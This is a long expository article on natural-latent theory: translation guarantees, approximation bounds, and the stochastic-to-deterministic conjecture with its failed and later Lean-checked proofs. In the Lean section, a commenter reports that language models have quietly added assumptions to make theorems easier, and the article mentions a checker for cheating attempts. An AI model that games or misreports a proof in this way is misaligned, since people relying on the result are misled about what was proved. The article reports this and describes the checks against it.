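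3. By redundancy, both of these equal Λ′, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can only be certain to agree if neither of them varies. (If each could be red or blue, there would sometimes be one of each.)
4. Each value of Λ therefore goes with exactly one value of Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents: The Math* compares the mediator to a pipe between X1 and X2. Information present at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so anyone who inspects the pipe can find it there.

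The approximate version follows from two inequalities:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1)

I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X2)

The first splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that X1 would remove and a part that it would leave. The second limits the part that X1 would remove. Once Λ is known, X1 has almost no information about X2, and X2 almost fixes Λ′, so X1 can't have much information about Λ′ either. Together they give

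H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ εmed + 2εred,

where εmed is the mediation error and εred is the larger of the two redundancy errors. *Natural Latents* has the same bound with a proof by diagrams, which attaches a copy of Λ′ to each observable at a cost of at most εred per copy.

A natural latent Λ is the smallest mediator, because it is redundant and so every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it mediates and so determines every other redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, which makes them "isomorphic", meaning that they contain the same information under different labels. In the approximate case, each has at most εmed + 2εred bits of entropy given the other.

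This uniqueness applies only to the information a latent carries. If a gear's speed and temperature together are a natural latent, so is the second gear-watcher's pair of mixtures, and under the theorem the two pairs are the same latent. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that abstractions are discrete.

### A thousand flips and a box of gas

In the worked example in *Natural Latents*, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which for heads and tails is the majority result, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X1 and X2. The bias mediates between them exactly, because all the flips are independent given the bias.

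Let Λ′ be the majority in the first batch. The first batch determines it exactly, so H(Λ′|X1) is zero. The second batch usually has the same majority, but not always. To find H(Λ′|X2), Wentworth and Lorell calculated the probability that the first batch was mostly heads for each possible number of heads in the second, then averaged the resulting entropies to get 0.058 bits. They also checked this roughly by hand. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so about 6% of coins are too close to fair for the majority to be predicted reliably. The majority has nearly one bit of entropy for these coins and almost none for the rest, so the average is about 0.06.

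With εmed = 0 and εred = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines Carol's majority to within about 0.12 bits. One of the two redundancy errors is zero, so tracking them separately halves the bound to 0.058. The true value of H(Λ′|Λ) is about 0.04 bits.

Carol's majority is not a natural latent. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and "mostly heads" doesn't convey that. The theorem requires only one latent that mediates and another that is redundant.

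Temperature is the standard example of a single latent that satisfies both conditions. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, either of two well-separated chunks is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Chaos scrambles the molecular details, so given the temperature, the details of one chunk barely help predict those of the other. If Bob has no notion of temperature and instead tracks the path of every molecule between the two chunks, those paths also mediate, so they must approximately determine the temperature. The temperature in turn determines any cruder fact that can be learned from either chunk alone, such as whether the gas is hotter than 50°C.

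Of two nearly equal variables, one can be a natural latent while the other is not. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives the example of many rolls of a die of unknown bias, where the bias is a natural latent but the average frequencies of the results are not. Someone who knows the exact frequencies and every roll but one can work out the last roll by counting which result is missing, so the rolls are not independent given the frequencies. The bias and the frequencies differ only in their last few digits, but those digits contain a lot of information about individual rolls. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from this kind of small difference.

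### What Alice can guarantee

The translation theorem in *Natural Latents* assumes that both agents' latents mediate between X1 and X2. Under this assumption, Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could have if and only if Alice's latent is natural.

The "if" half is minimality. Bob's latent is a mediator, and every mediator determines a natural latent.

The "only if" half follows from Bob's freedom to choose any mediator as his latent. X1 itself mediates between X1 and X2, because once X1 is known, X2 cannot help predict it any further. Bob may therefore use X1 as his latent, and Alice's guarantee must cover that case, so her latent must be a function of X1. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X2. Together, these requirements are the redundancy condition. Her latent mediates by assumption, so it is natural. If Alice's guarantee holds only to within ε bits, her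 latent still satisfies redundancy to within ε bits.

The assumption that Alice's latent mediates can't be dropped. Without it, Alice could meet her guarantee with a constant latent, which is a function of everything but contains no information.

The guarantee also holds in only one direction. If Bob tracks every molecule, Alice's temperature is a function of his latent, but not vice versa. Translation is guaranteed both ways only if both latents are natural. A latent that isn't natural may still translate for a particular Bob, such as one who uses the same latent, but Alice can't count on this in advance.

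Three assumptions limit where the theorem applies. The first is that the agents make the same joint predictions about X1 and X2. They may disagree about everything else, and they may both be wrong, because the independence only has to hold within each agent's own model.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same X1 and X2. In the paper these are typically regions separated in space or time, although the mathematics doesn't require it. If Alice's observables are the states of two gas chunks and Bob's are the sum and difference of some measurements on them, a latent that mediates between Bob's observables need not mediate between Alice's.

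Finally, Bob's latent has to account for everything that X1 and X2 have in common. An agent that used a memorised table to predict a flower's colour from its height could match Alice's predictions perfectly without having any such latent.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest two uses. Agents who want to communicate could look for parts of the world that have natural latents and attach words to those, though they would still have to work out which words go with which parts. A scientist could check whether a concept is likely to survive a change of theory. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory's latents explain all the interaction between those parts, then any natural latent in the old theory must be a function of the new theory's latents. The paper's motivating case is general relativity, which has to reduce to Newtonian gravity under the right conditions.

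### How the definition changed

The theorem took this form only after two earlier versions.

| Version | Redundancy condition | Relation between the latents | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 post | Leaving out any one observable loses no information about the latent | They interact only through the observables | A mediator has all the information about the observables that a redundant latent has |
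| March 2025 draft | The same | The same | Alice's latent is a function of Bob's plus noise |
| September 2025 paper | Each observable alone determines the latent | No condition needed | Alice's latent is a function of Bob's |

The weaker redundancy condition of 2023 lets a latent contain irrelevant noise. In *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell gave the example of 1,000 flips of a biased coin. The bias is one natural latent, and the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033 is another. Both contain the same information about the flips, but nobody could compute the second from the first. In June 2024 they added a proof that this problem disappears if the observables nearly determine both latents, which rules out the second latent because the flips don't determine the rainfall.

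Noise also made it unclear what translation meant. Alice's model relates her latent to the observables, and Bob's model does the same for his, but neither relates the two latents to each other. The March 2025 draft of *Natural Latents* solved this by adding the condition that the latents are independent given the observables. Alice can always satisfy it by redrawing her latent from its distribution given the observables, using fresh randomness. The September version doesn't need the condition, because a latent that each observable determines has a definite value in anyone's model.

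This simpler, stricter condition excludes stochastic natural latents, and whether each of those has a deterministic counterpart became a separate research problem. It also excludes some familiar examples unless one regroups the data. Any 999 of 1,000 die rolls give nearly the same estimate of the die's bias, which is enough for the 2023 condition, and the 2025 paper still describes the example in those terms. But a single roll gives very little information about the bias. The paper goes on to recommend treating the first 500 rolls as X1 and the other 500 as X2, which comes much closer to satisfying its own definition.

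### When a natural latent exists

Some pairs of observables have no useful natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives the example of two flips of a coin of unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip is not enough to estimate it. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that no natural latent exists here "to a good approximation". If all biases are equally likely, the two flips share only 0.08 bits of information. A constant latent satisfies redundancy perfectly and fails mediation by exactly that amount, so it is a natural latent to within 0.08 bits, a smaller error than the 0.12-bit bound in Carol's example. An approximation is therefore good, and the latent interesting, only if the errors are small compared with the information the observables share.

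*Natural Latents* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an exact natural latent over X1 and X2 to exist. There must be functions f1 and f2 for which f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, and X1 and X2 must be independent given this shared value. The first condition is a deterministic constraint of the kind that carried information down the telephone chains. If both conditions hold, the shared value is a natural latent, and any exact natural latent provides such a constraint.

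For two variables with finitely many values, a mechanical test shows whether an exact natural latent exists. Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014), in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, describe a graph with a dot for every value of each variable and a line between any two values that can occur together. The connected piece containing an outcome is the "common part" of the two variables, and either variable alone is enough to identify it. Suppose that X1 and X2 are numbers from 1 to 10 that are always both low (1 to 5) or both high (6 to 10) but otherwise random. The graph has two pieces, and the choice between them is an exact natural latent that carries one bit of information. If the two numbers also tend to be close together within each piece, the common part doesn't explain all of the correlation, so there is no exact natural latent.

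The exact case of natural latents was already well understood in information theory before it had that name. Banerjee (2015), in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems*, used the same two conditions, under which a common variable "perfectly resolves" two others. Wang and colleagues listed several equivalent conditions from earlier work, one of which is the existence of a latent that meets the 2023 definition. Neither paper is about agents translating each other's concepts.

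The common part was also known to be fragile. Peter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of two variables in 1973 as the entropy of their common part. Banerjee describes a pair for which this is one bit without noise and zero with any noise. The LessWrong post *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) has a simpler example, in which X2 copies a fair coin X1 except that 1% of the time X2 is a fresh flip. The two still share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but every combination of values is now possible, so the graph is connected and the common part is empty.

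However, a latent can still be approximately natural with noise this small. If Λ is the original coin, it mediates exactly between X1 and X2, X1 determines it exactly, and X2 leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. A record that is wrong 10% of the time would leave 0.47 bits.

Aaron Wyner's 1975 measure of common information is the smallest amount of information about X1 and X2 that a mediator can contain. For a coin and a record of it with a 10% error rate, this is 0.873 bits, although the two share only 0.531 bits of mutual information. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result that the gap between these two numbers is the lowest total redundancy error an exact mediator can have, using the looser 2023 definition of redundancy. In this example, the gap is 0.34 bits.

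*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), the next post in the same series, applies this reasoning to observables that follow a joint normal distribution. As X1 and X2 become more alike, the part of an exact mediator that cannot be recovered from one observable grows towards half a bit, and it vanishes only if the observables are identical. Allowing some mediation error reduces this part, but when the observables are highly correlated, the larger of the errors cannot go below about 0.2 bits.

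The same half bit appears when estimating a coin's bias. If Alice and Bob see separate long runs of flips of the same length, adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her half a bit more information about the bias, however long the runs are. For a six-sided die, which has five independent probabilities, the gain would be about two and a half bits.

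This qualifies the standard examples of temperature and the bias of a die, which the 2025 paper presents as approximate natural latents in a passage it describes as containing no formalism. A latent with infinitely many digits fails the paper's entropy condition because no finite amount of data determines all of them. Rounding the temperature makes it recoverable from either chunk, but both chunks then contain some information about the removed digits, so the mediation error increases.

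An error of a fraction of a bit is negligible for a gas. A few cubic centimetres of air determine the temperature to roughly one part in ten billion, so two such volumes share around 30 bits of information about it. The same error matters far more for a vague concept about which two observers share only a bit or two.

### Tiny mixtures

The approximation bounds cover errors in mediation and redundancy, but still assume that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, which no human and AI system ever will. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, June 2024) showed that when two agents' predictions are close in KL divergence, their natural latents need not be close.

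The counterexample is a communication channel with a million-bit input X1 and a million-bit output X2. Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, so that X2 is a copy of X1, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and that X2 is random noise. Each assigns the other's view a probability of 1/2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, because it takes about 50 bits of evidence to move from one view to the other. This is tiny compared with the million bits going through the channel. For Alice, the whole message is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, X1 determines it exactly, and X2 determines it except in the one-in-2⁵⁰ case where a million bits go missing, for an average error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, an empty latent is natural. It satisfies redundancy exactly and fails mediation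 by about a billionth of a bit. Both latents very nearly satisfy the naturality conditions, yet they differ by a million bits.

A larger channel doesn't help. If each agent gives the other's view a probability of 1/2ᴹ and the channel carries 2^(M/2) bits, the errors shrink towards zero as M grows. The divergence between the agents grows only in proportion to M, but the difference between their latents grows exponentially.

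Alice and Bob disagree about practically everything that will come out of the channel, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that the two distributions are intuitively very different. If the channel always behaves the same way, the agents would agree after comparing the first hundred bits of one message. The example rules out a theorem that uses KL divergence as its only test of closeness.

They considered three ways forward. One was to measure closeness differently, but they were reluctant to give up KL divergence because they hoped to connect the theory to thermodynamics. Another was to assume a single true distribution and have both agents look for latents that are natural over it.

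The third was to demand more of a natural latent. An agent can build one by resampling each observable given the others, and for any one distribution the result is nearly as good as the best available latent. In the channel example, the resampled latents still differ in content by about a million bits, but given the value of either latent, Alice and Bob now disagree about the channel by only about 100 bits on average. In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proved that some bound of this kind holds in general. They called the bound mediocre because it gets worse in proportion to the number of variables, but this matters little for an agent that applies it to a few variables at a time. A follow-up, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (August 2024), shows that if a latent over a mixture of distributions remains natural when the proportions of the mixture change, it is also natural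 over each distribution in the mixture.

Some readers of the original post doubted that there was anything to fix. One pointed out that a single short paper can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain, and researchers who read it may then rightly change their concepts a great deal. The same commenter suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each incompatible hypothesis and assign probabilities to them, as people seem to do, rather than derive one latent from a mixture of the hypotheses.

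These objections make the counterexample less alarming, since Alice and Bob have good reason to use different concepts when one thinks the channel works and the other thinks it is broken. But the objections don't provide a measure of closeness under which a theorem would hold. The 2025 paper still assumes exact agreement, so its guarantee does not yet cover a human and an AI system whose predictions are only similar.

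### What this implies about minds

The translation theorem takes both agents' models as given, however they were learned, so it doesn't imply that Bob will learn Alice's concept. The proof allows him to use X1 as his latent, which in the gas example means memorising one chunk molecule by molecule. Temperature is then a function of his latent, but no part of his model need correspond to temperature. Someone searching the model for temperature would have to know which function to compute, and computing it might be infeasible.

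The convergence result is that if two minds make the same predictions about the same observables, and both use natural latents over them, their latents contain the same information. Proving the universality hypothesis would also require showing that many kinds of mind do end up using natural latents.

*Natural Latents* gives two intuitive arguments for expecting natural latents to be common, and also appeals to similarities among trained neural networks. The first argument starts from minimality. A system that predicts some observables from others through a limited-bandwidth channel benefits from passing on the smallest variable sufficient for the prediction. The second starts from maximality. A system that cannot rely on any single input benefits from tracking information that many inputs reveal, and a natural latent is the most informative variable of that kind. Wentworth and Lorell say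 only that one should "intuitively expect" this in such systems, and that the question was not the paper's main focus.

Both arguments are plausible, but minds could still differ. A system that is short of memory and can tolerate some errors might keep less than the natural latent, for example by recording only whether the gas is hotter than 50°C. A system that needs robustness has a reason to use redundant information, but not to use all of it unless its goals require that. A theorem about convergence would have to specify the learner, its limits and what it is trying to predict, and the 2025 paper specifies none of these.

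## The stochastic-to-deterministic theorem: a failed proof and its replacement

The translation theorem applies to latents that each observable nearly determines, but many useful latents contain more detail than a single observable reveals. Suppose that on cold mornings a bathroom mirror fogs up and the person in front of it gets goose pimples. The two go together because of the temperature, so once you know the temperature, the mirror doesn't help you predict the goose pimples. Someone who has looked at the mirror also learns almost nothing more about the temperature from their skin. But they still don't know the temperature, since the mirror could be foggy at 5°C or 12°C. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one.

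Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors that are not much larger. A reader of their August 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave the example of a mirror that fogs and skin that gets goose pimples in the cold, where the deterministic latent would be something like "cold enough to fog the mirror". Wentworth approved of the example, and another reader added that it works only if fog and goose pimples start at about the same temperature. If the mirror fogs below 15°C and the skin reacts below 5°C, a foggy mirror and smooth skin together suggest a temperature in between, so the skin adds information.

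Deterministic and stochastic natural latents have the same mediation error, I(X1;X2|Λ), but different redundancy errors. The deterministic errors are H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2), as in the translation theorem. The stochastic errors are I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1), the information each observable adds about the latent when the other is known. The stochastic errors are never larger than the deterministic ones, because an observable cannot add more information about the latent than is still missing once the other is known.

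### Why the conjecture mattered

Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data. The three stochastic conditions together mean that each of the variables X1, X2 and Λ mediates between the other two, so a researcher can search a dataset by checking triples of variables. Deterministic latents, which Wentworth and Lorell introduced in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (July 2024), give cleaner guarantees because no noise interferes with translation.

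The March 2025 draft of *Natural Latents* used stochastic latents. Wentworth and Lorell later called it mediocre and blamed an "ugly and confusing caveat" that ran through the whole paper. They had known that deterministic latents would be neater, but feared that assuming them would exclude cases that matter in reality. If true, the conjecture would let them use deterministic latents without losing generality. On 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and said that errors two or three times as large would be fine.

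The theorem is easy to prove in the exact case, where the stochastic natural latent has no error. The latent then consists of the common part of X1 and X2, possibly with irrelevant noise, and removing the noise leaves a deterministic natural latent.

Approximation makes this much harder, as one person who tried for the bounty found with a set of 32 coins. Their chances of heads rise in equal steps from 0 to 1, and each coin has a five-digit binary label giving its place in the order. Someone draws a coin, tosses it 200 times for X1 and another 200 times for X2. The label mediates exactly between X1 and X2, but 200 tosses are too few to determine its last digit. Dropping digits from the end removes the ones that the tosses can't settle, but, like rounding a temperature, it leaves more of the correlation between the two batches unexplained. Wentworth thought this was one of the better approaches.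 The difficulty was to show that for any distribution there is a good point at which to stop dropping digits.

### The August 2025 proof

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. On 22 August 2025 they announced a proof and closed the bounty. In terms of the mirror, it went like this:

1. Replace the temperature with a new one, drawn at random from the temperatures that are likely given the state of the mirror. The skin now adds nothing at all about the new latent once the mirror is known, so one redundancy condition holds exactly.
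2. Improve this latent until no error can fall without another rising. (Economists call such a point Pareto optimal.)
3. Merge any values of the latent that imply the same probabilities for the mirror. Wentworth and Lorell argued that merging costs nothing at such an optimum, and that afterwards the mirror determines the latent.

Step 2 doesn't show how to find the improved latent. Wentworth and Lorell were surprised by how well step 3 worked. When they had optimized latents numerically without the resampling in step 1, the results often lacked the necessary structure. The whole argument therefore depended on step 1 not making the other errors much worse.

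A separate post, Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), was supposed to establish this. Its lemma starts with a latent Λ whose two redundancy errors are at most ε. A new latent Λ′ is a fresh draw from the distribution of Λ given X2. By construction, X1 adds no information about Λ′ once X2 is known, so one redundancy error is zero. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that the other, I(Λ′;X2|X1), is at most 9ε.

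The 9 came from adding three distances and squaring the total. These are Hellinger distances, meaning the ordinary straight-line distance between two distributions after taking the square root of every probability. KL divergences can't be added this way, because the divergences from P to Q and from Q to R can sum to much less than the divergence from P to R. When two distributions are nearly equal, their KL divergence is about twice their squared Hellinger distance, so the lemma's two assumptions put certain pairs of distributions within about √ε of each other. The argument chains three such pairs together, so the total distance is at most 3√ε, and squaring gives 9ε.

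This reasoning covers only small errors. To extend it to large ones, Wentworth and Lorell replaced Λ with a variable that occasionally equals Λ and is otherwise blank. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so any large violation of the bound could be turned into a tiny one, and ruling out tiny violations would rule out all of them. One reader was suspicious of this step because it "feels like magic".

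### What was wrong with it

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, but the proof appeared just before they started. They decided to work through it and improve the bound instead. After about 20 hours they found that the two halves of the lemma don't fit together, and they reported this in mid-October 2025.

The second-order approximation is the start of a series in powers of √(Q/P) − 1, where P and Q are the probabilities that the two distributions give to an outcome. The later terms are negligible only if Q/P is close to 1. The blanking trick makes the errors small by scaling P and Q down together, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose some outcome has probability 100z under P and z under Q. As z shrinks, the divergence and its approximation both go to zero, but the divergence stays about 2.2 times the approximation. If P/Q is a million instead of 100,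 the divergence stays about 6.4 times the approximation, and this factor grows without limit as P/Q increases.

Wentworth and Lorell first thought the flaw might not be fatal, because the unwanted term also goes to zero. But everything it has to be compared with goes to zero too, and they soon agreed that the approximation was invalid.

An example with a fire alarm shows how the lemma itself fails. Suppose the chance of a fire on a given day is one in a trillion, every fire sets off the alarm, and false alarms are equally rare. X1 is whether there is a fire, X2 is whether the alarm rings, and the latent is a copy of X1. The latent mediates exactly between X1 and X2, and X1 determines the latent. The alarm rings on two days in a trillion and leaves one bit of uncertainty about the latent on those days, so the only error is two trillionths of a bit.

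Now resample the latent from the alarm. Whenever the alarm rings, the new latent is "fire" half the time, whether or not there is one, so half of all false alarms get the label "fire". For someone who knows only that there is no fire, this label has a chance of one in two trillion, and seeing it is a surprise of about 41 bits. Averaged over all days, the new error is about 20 trillionths of a bit. That is 10.1 times the original error, and the lemma promised at most 9. Rarer fires make the ratio as large as one likes. (The lemma assumed that no combination of values is strictly impossible, but giving the impossible ones a small enough probability hardly changes these numbers.)

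Gillen and Harwood's counterexamples were more complicated but also put nearly all the probability on one outcome. The first had a ratio just above 10. With Lorell's help, they found families of cases in which the ratio has no limit. One family included probabilities around 10⁻⁹¹. Both teams had taken such small numbers for rounding errors. Wentworth and Lorell had dismissed similar violations in their own searches, and either Gillen or Harwood spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before repeating the calculation with software that keeps as many digits as necessary. That software later turned out to have a bug that occasionally dropped precision without warning.

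The lemma was false, so the proof of the conjecture failed. At one point Wentworth and Lorell were more than 80% sure that there was a fatal flaw in "a pretty big chunk of our theory". This was too pessimistic, because nobody had a counterexample to the conjecture itself. Gillen and Harwood searched for one and always found a deterministic latent whose error was within about a factor of two of the best stochastic latent's.

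### Which results had relied on it

None of the theorems in the September 2025 version of *Natural Latents* used the broken proof. They assume deterministic redundancy, and their proofs don't depend on any result about stochastic latents. But the paper lost a reason to think that this assumption is harmless. In the forum version, Wentworth and Lorell had written that the August proof allowed them to use deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality", and they had to retract that sentence.

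Their plans suffered more, because they had expected to largely abandon stochastic latents and base nearly all their later work on the result. One of their two immediate projects was to look for triples of variables in datasets and compute the deterministic latent behind each. Without the theorem, they had no guarantee that such a latent existed.

### Partial repairs

Wentworth and Lorell first tried to save the lemma while keeping KL divergence. With some help from a language model, they proved that forcing both redundancy conditions on a distribution, one after the other, gives a total divergence from the original distribution of at most the sum of the two separate divergences. The August proof needed a different bound. In the fire alarm example, the original distribution never attaches the label "fire" to a false alarm, so an average over that distribution leaves out the 41-bit surprise.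 The lemma needed an average over the resampled distribution, in which these labels do occur.

On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a version that changes the measure of error, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions with their average M:

JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

M gives every outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so no outcome can be more than one bit more surprising under M than under P or Q. A 41-bit surprise is impossible. The square root of the divergence is also a true distance, so the geometric argument works without any approximation. Lorell showed that if the original errors are ε1, ε2 and εmed, resampling from X1 removes the first redundancy error and leaves the others at no more than

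(2√ε1 + √ε2)² and (2√ε1 + √εmed)².

Both are at most 5(ε1 + ε2 + εmed). Unlike the failed lemma, this result covers mediation as well as redundancy.

Lorell admitted that the Jensen–Shannon divergence looked somewhat ad hoc and wasn't sure whether to rebuild the theory on it. One commenter argued for keeping KL divergence because it measures how much worse a mind predicts or compresses the world when it uses the wrong model, and this penalty is supposed to be why minds prefer good abstractions. That seems a strong reason. Jensen–Shannon divergence penalizes even very surprising mistakes by at most one bit, so a theory built on it would be easier to prove things about but less relevant to prediction. The result also repaired only the resampling lemma, and the conjecture in its original form was still open.

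Gillen and Harwood, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), reported on three months of attempts to prove the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem. They started from two deterministic latents that exist for every distribution. The first is a constant, which has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X1;X2). The second is a copy of X1, which has no mediation error and is determined by X1, so its only error is H(X1|X2). The constant is best when the observables are nearly independent, and the copy is best when they are nearly identical.

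The worst cases are in between. Suppose X1 is a fair coin and X2 is a record of it that is wrong 11% of the time. The constant and the copy then have the same total error, and no other deterministic latent does better. A noisy latent does better if it takes the shared value 95% of the time and the opposite value 5% of the time when the coin and the record agree, and is a fair coin toss when they disagree.

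| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Sum of redundancy errors (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noisy latent (stochastic errors) | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

So noise can be an advantage. The best deterministic total here is about 1.82 times the best stochastic total, and Gillen and Harwood found no higher ratio among pairs of two-valued observables. For three-valued observables, which are harder to search, the highest reliable ratios clustered around 1.79.

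They almost had a proof for two-valued observables that are each evenly split, as in the example. With computer algebra they found a formula for the noisy latent and showed that no small change improves it. They still had to rule out that some very different latent is better, which they expected to be easy.

For the general case, Gillen and Harwood hoped to show that no stochastic latent can do much better than the constant or the copy. A commenter showed that this cannot work by giving a counterexample in which X1 and X2 are strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, while the constant and the copies all have errors of k bits. Gillen and Harwood agreed. They had no other promising approach, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

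### The Lean proof

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026 Lorell published a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. He had spent about a month experimenting with ways of getting language models to formalize the problem and prove it. The theorem is that there is a universal constant C with the following property. For any X1 and X2 with finitely many possible values, some function G of the observables satisfies

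I(X1;X2|G) + H(G|X1) + H(G|X2) ≤ C · [ I(X1;X2|V) + I(V;X1|X2) + I(V;X2|X1) ]

for every latent V. The left side is the total error of G as a deterministic natural latent, and the right side is C times the total error of V as a stochastic one. C doesn't depend on how many values the observables have, which matters because a bound that grew with the size of the system would be useless for anything like a gas. If each of V's three errors is at most ε, each of G's is at most 3Cε.

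Lorell's first value for C was 1771. Another contributor used Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic, to bring it down to 698, and a later revision reached 96. Lorell had guessed from numerical tests that the best possible constant was about 1.84, close to what Gillen and Harwood had found, but a further Lean proof showed that it is at least 1.948. The best constant is therefore between 1.948 and 96. Lorell expected it to be between 2 and 5, and the people working on the upper bound were hopeful about reaching single digits.

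The gap matters in practice. A constant latent always has a total error of I(X1;X2), so a guarantee weaker than that is empty. Two small volumes of air share around 30 bits of information about the temperature. As a stochastic natural latent, the temperature has a total error of about one bit, and no latent can have a total error below 0.2 bits. With C = 1771, the theorem's upper bound on the best deterministic latent's total error is between about 350 and 1,800 bits, which guarantees nothing. With C = 96, the bound is between 19 and 96 bits, so the theorem still guarantees little or nothing for the standard example. With C = 2, it would be at most about 2 bits. Rounding the temperature sensibly does far better than the proved bound, which is why nobody was surprised that the conjecture is true.

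Lean guarantees that the proof is valid but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. Commenters raised this at once, and one had seen language models quietly add assumptions to make a theorem easier. A good independent check was available because someone else had formalized the conjecture without AI before Lorell's proof appeared. Lorell's files proved that version too, with a little extra code to connect the two. The same person also ran the result through a checker designed to catch attempts to cheat, which ordinary Lean checking is less good at.

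The worry turned out to be reasonable when the theorem was extended to more observables. A contributor working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number. The contributor had read and approved the definitions before noticing that the theorem covered only the weaker kind of redundancy, in which all the observables except one are enough to recover the latent. The intended theorem was about latents that any single observable determines. An updated version proves both cases and all those in between.

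People might not have believed any of this without Lean. Another commenter had spent about two weeks asking Claude Fable to prove the same theorem and received what looked like a proof with a large constant. While trying to formalize it, the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the commenter gave up without knowing how much of the proof was valid.

### A stronger version that is false

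Lorell's inequality adds the three errors together, so G may have a larger mediation error than V as long as its redundancy errors are small enough to compensate. One commenter wanted a stricter result, in which a deterministic G has a mediation error no larger than V's and redundancy errors at most a constant times V's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, which another commenter posted.

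This example uses a coin and a faulty record again. With an error rate of 11%, the coin and the record share 0.5 bits of information, and each leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the other. V shows the coin's value 1% of the time, at random, and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 99% of 0.5 bits, or 0.495 bits. The record leaves uncertainty about V only when V isn't blank, so the redundancy errors add up to 1% of 0.5 bits, or 0.005 bits.

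A constant G has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, which is too large. Every other deterministic G has redundancy errors of at least 0.5 bits in total. Put the four combinations of coin and record in a two-by-two grid. If G differs between two combinations in the same row or column, one observable fails to determine G there, which adds 0.25 bits of error. The four neighbouring pairs form a closed ring, so if G changes once around the ring, it must change at least once more to return to its starting value. The qualifying G with the smallest redundancy error therefore has 100 times V's redundancy error. If V shows the coin's value one time in a thousand, the factor is 1,000.

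The stricter version fails because it requires G to have exactly the same mediation error as V. A noisy latent can mix "copy the coin" and "stay blank" in any proportion, but a deterministic latent must do one or the other. If G may have slightly more mediation error than V, the constant qualifies. Lorell's theorem is unaffected because V and the constant both have a total error of 0.5 bits in this example. The commenter who had proposed the stricter version accepted that it was false and started looking for a weaker one.

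### What an unreadable proof is worth

Wentworth and Lorell's reason for working with deterministic latents is sound again, at least when the stochastic errors are very small compared with the information the observables share. If each of three variables almost perfectly mediates between the other two, we now know that a deterministic natural latent exists. By the earlier results about mediators, this latent also contains nearly all the information about the observables that the stochastic one did.

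The theorem doesn't specify what the deterministic latent is. A computer can try every function when the observables have only a few values, but the number of functions soon becomes unmanageable as the number of values grows. Lorell therefore wanted a constructive proof. The failed August proof was more informative in one respect, because it described the deterministic latent as the result of merging values of a noisy one, although it didn't show exactly how to obtain it.

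Nobody yet knows why the theorem is true. Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose, joking that it was not presentable, and had not studied it closely. When a reader asked whether the difficulty meant that some intermediate theory was missing or that the conjecture was unnatural, Lorell had no idea. A constant as large as 96 suggests that the proof uses many loose estimates. If the best constant is about 2, a proof that gets close to it would have to follow the real structure of the problem, and readers would probably learn much more from it. One commenter promised to spend as long as necessary understanding such a proof if anyone found one.

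The effort may also have been out of proportion to the result. One of the people working on the Lean proofs enjoyed the challenge but thought the theorem was less important to research on natural abstractions than many other open questions. That seems fair, because although it would have been awkward if the two definitions of a natural latent had not matched, the theorem connecting them doesn't bear on whether minds use latents of either kind.

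### The bounty on maximal redundant latents

In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (May 2025), Wentworth and Lorell offered a second bounty, this time for a stronger conjecture. They dropped the mediation condition and considered latents that only have to be stochastically redundant to within ε. They wanted a proof that any two observables have a maximal latent of this kind, Ω, which contains nearly all the information about the observables that any other such latent contains. Ω also had to be nearly a function of the observables, with all its errors at most a small constant times ε. They offered $500 for the proof and another $500 because a good enough solution would also have settled the first conjecture.

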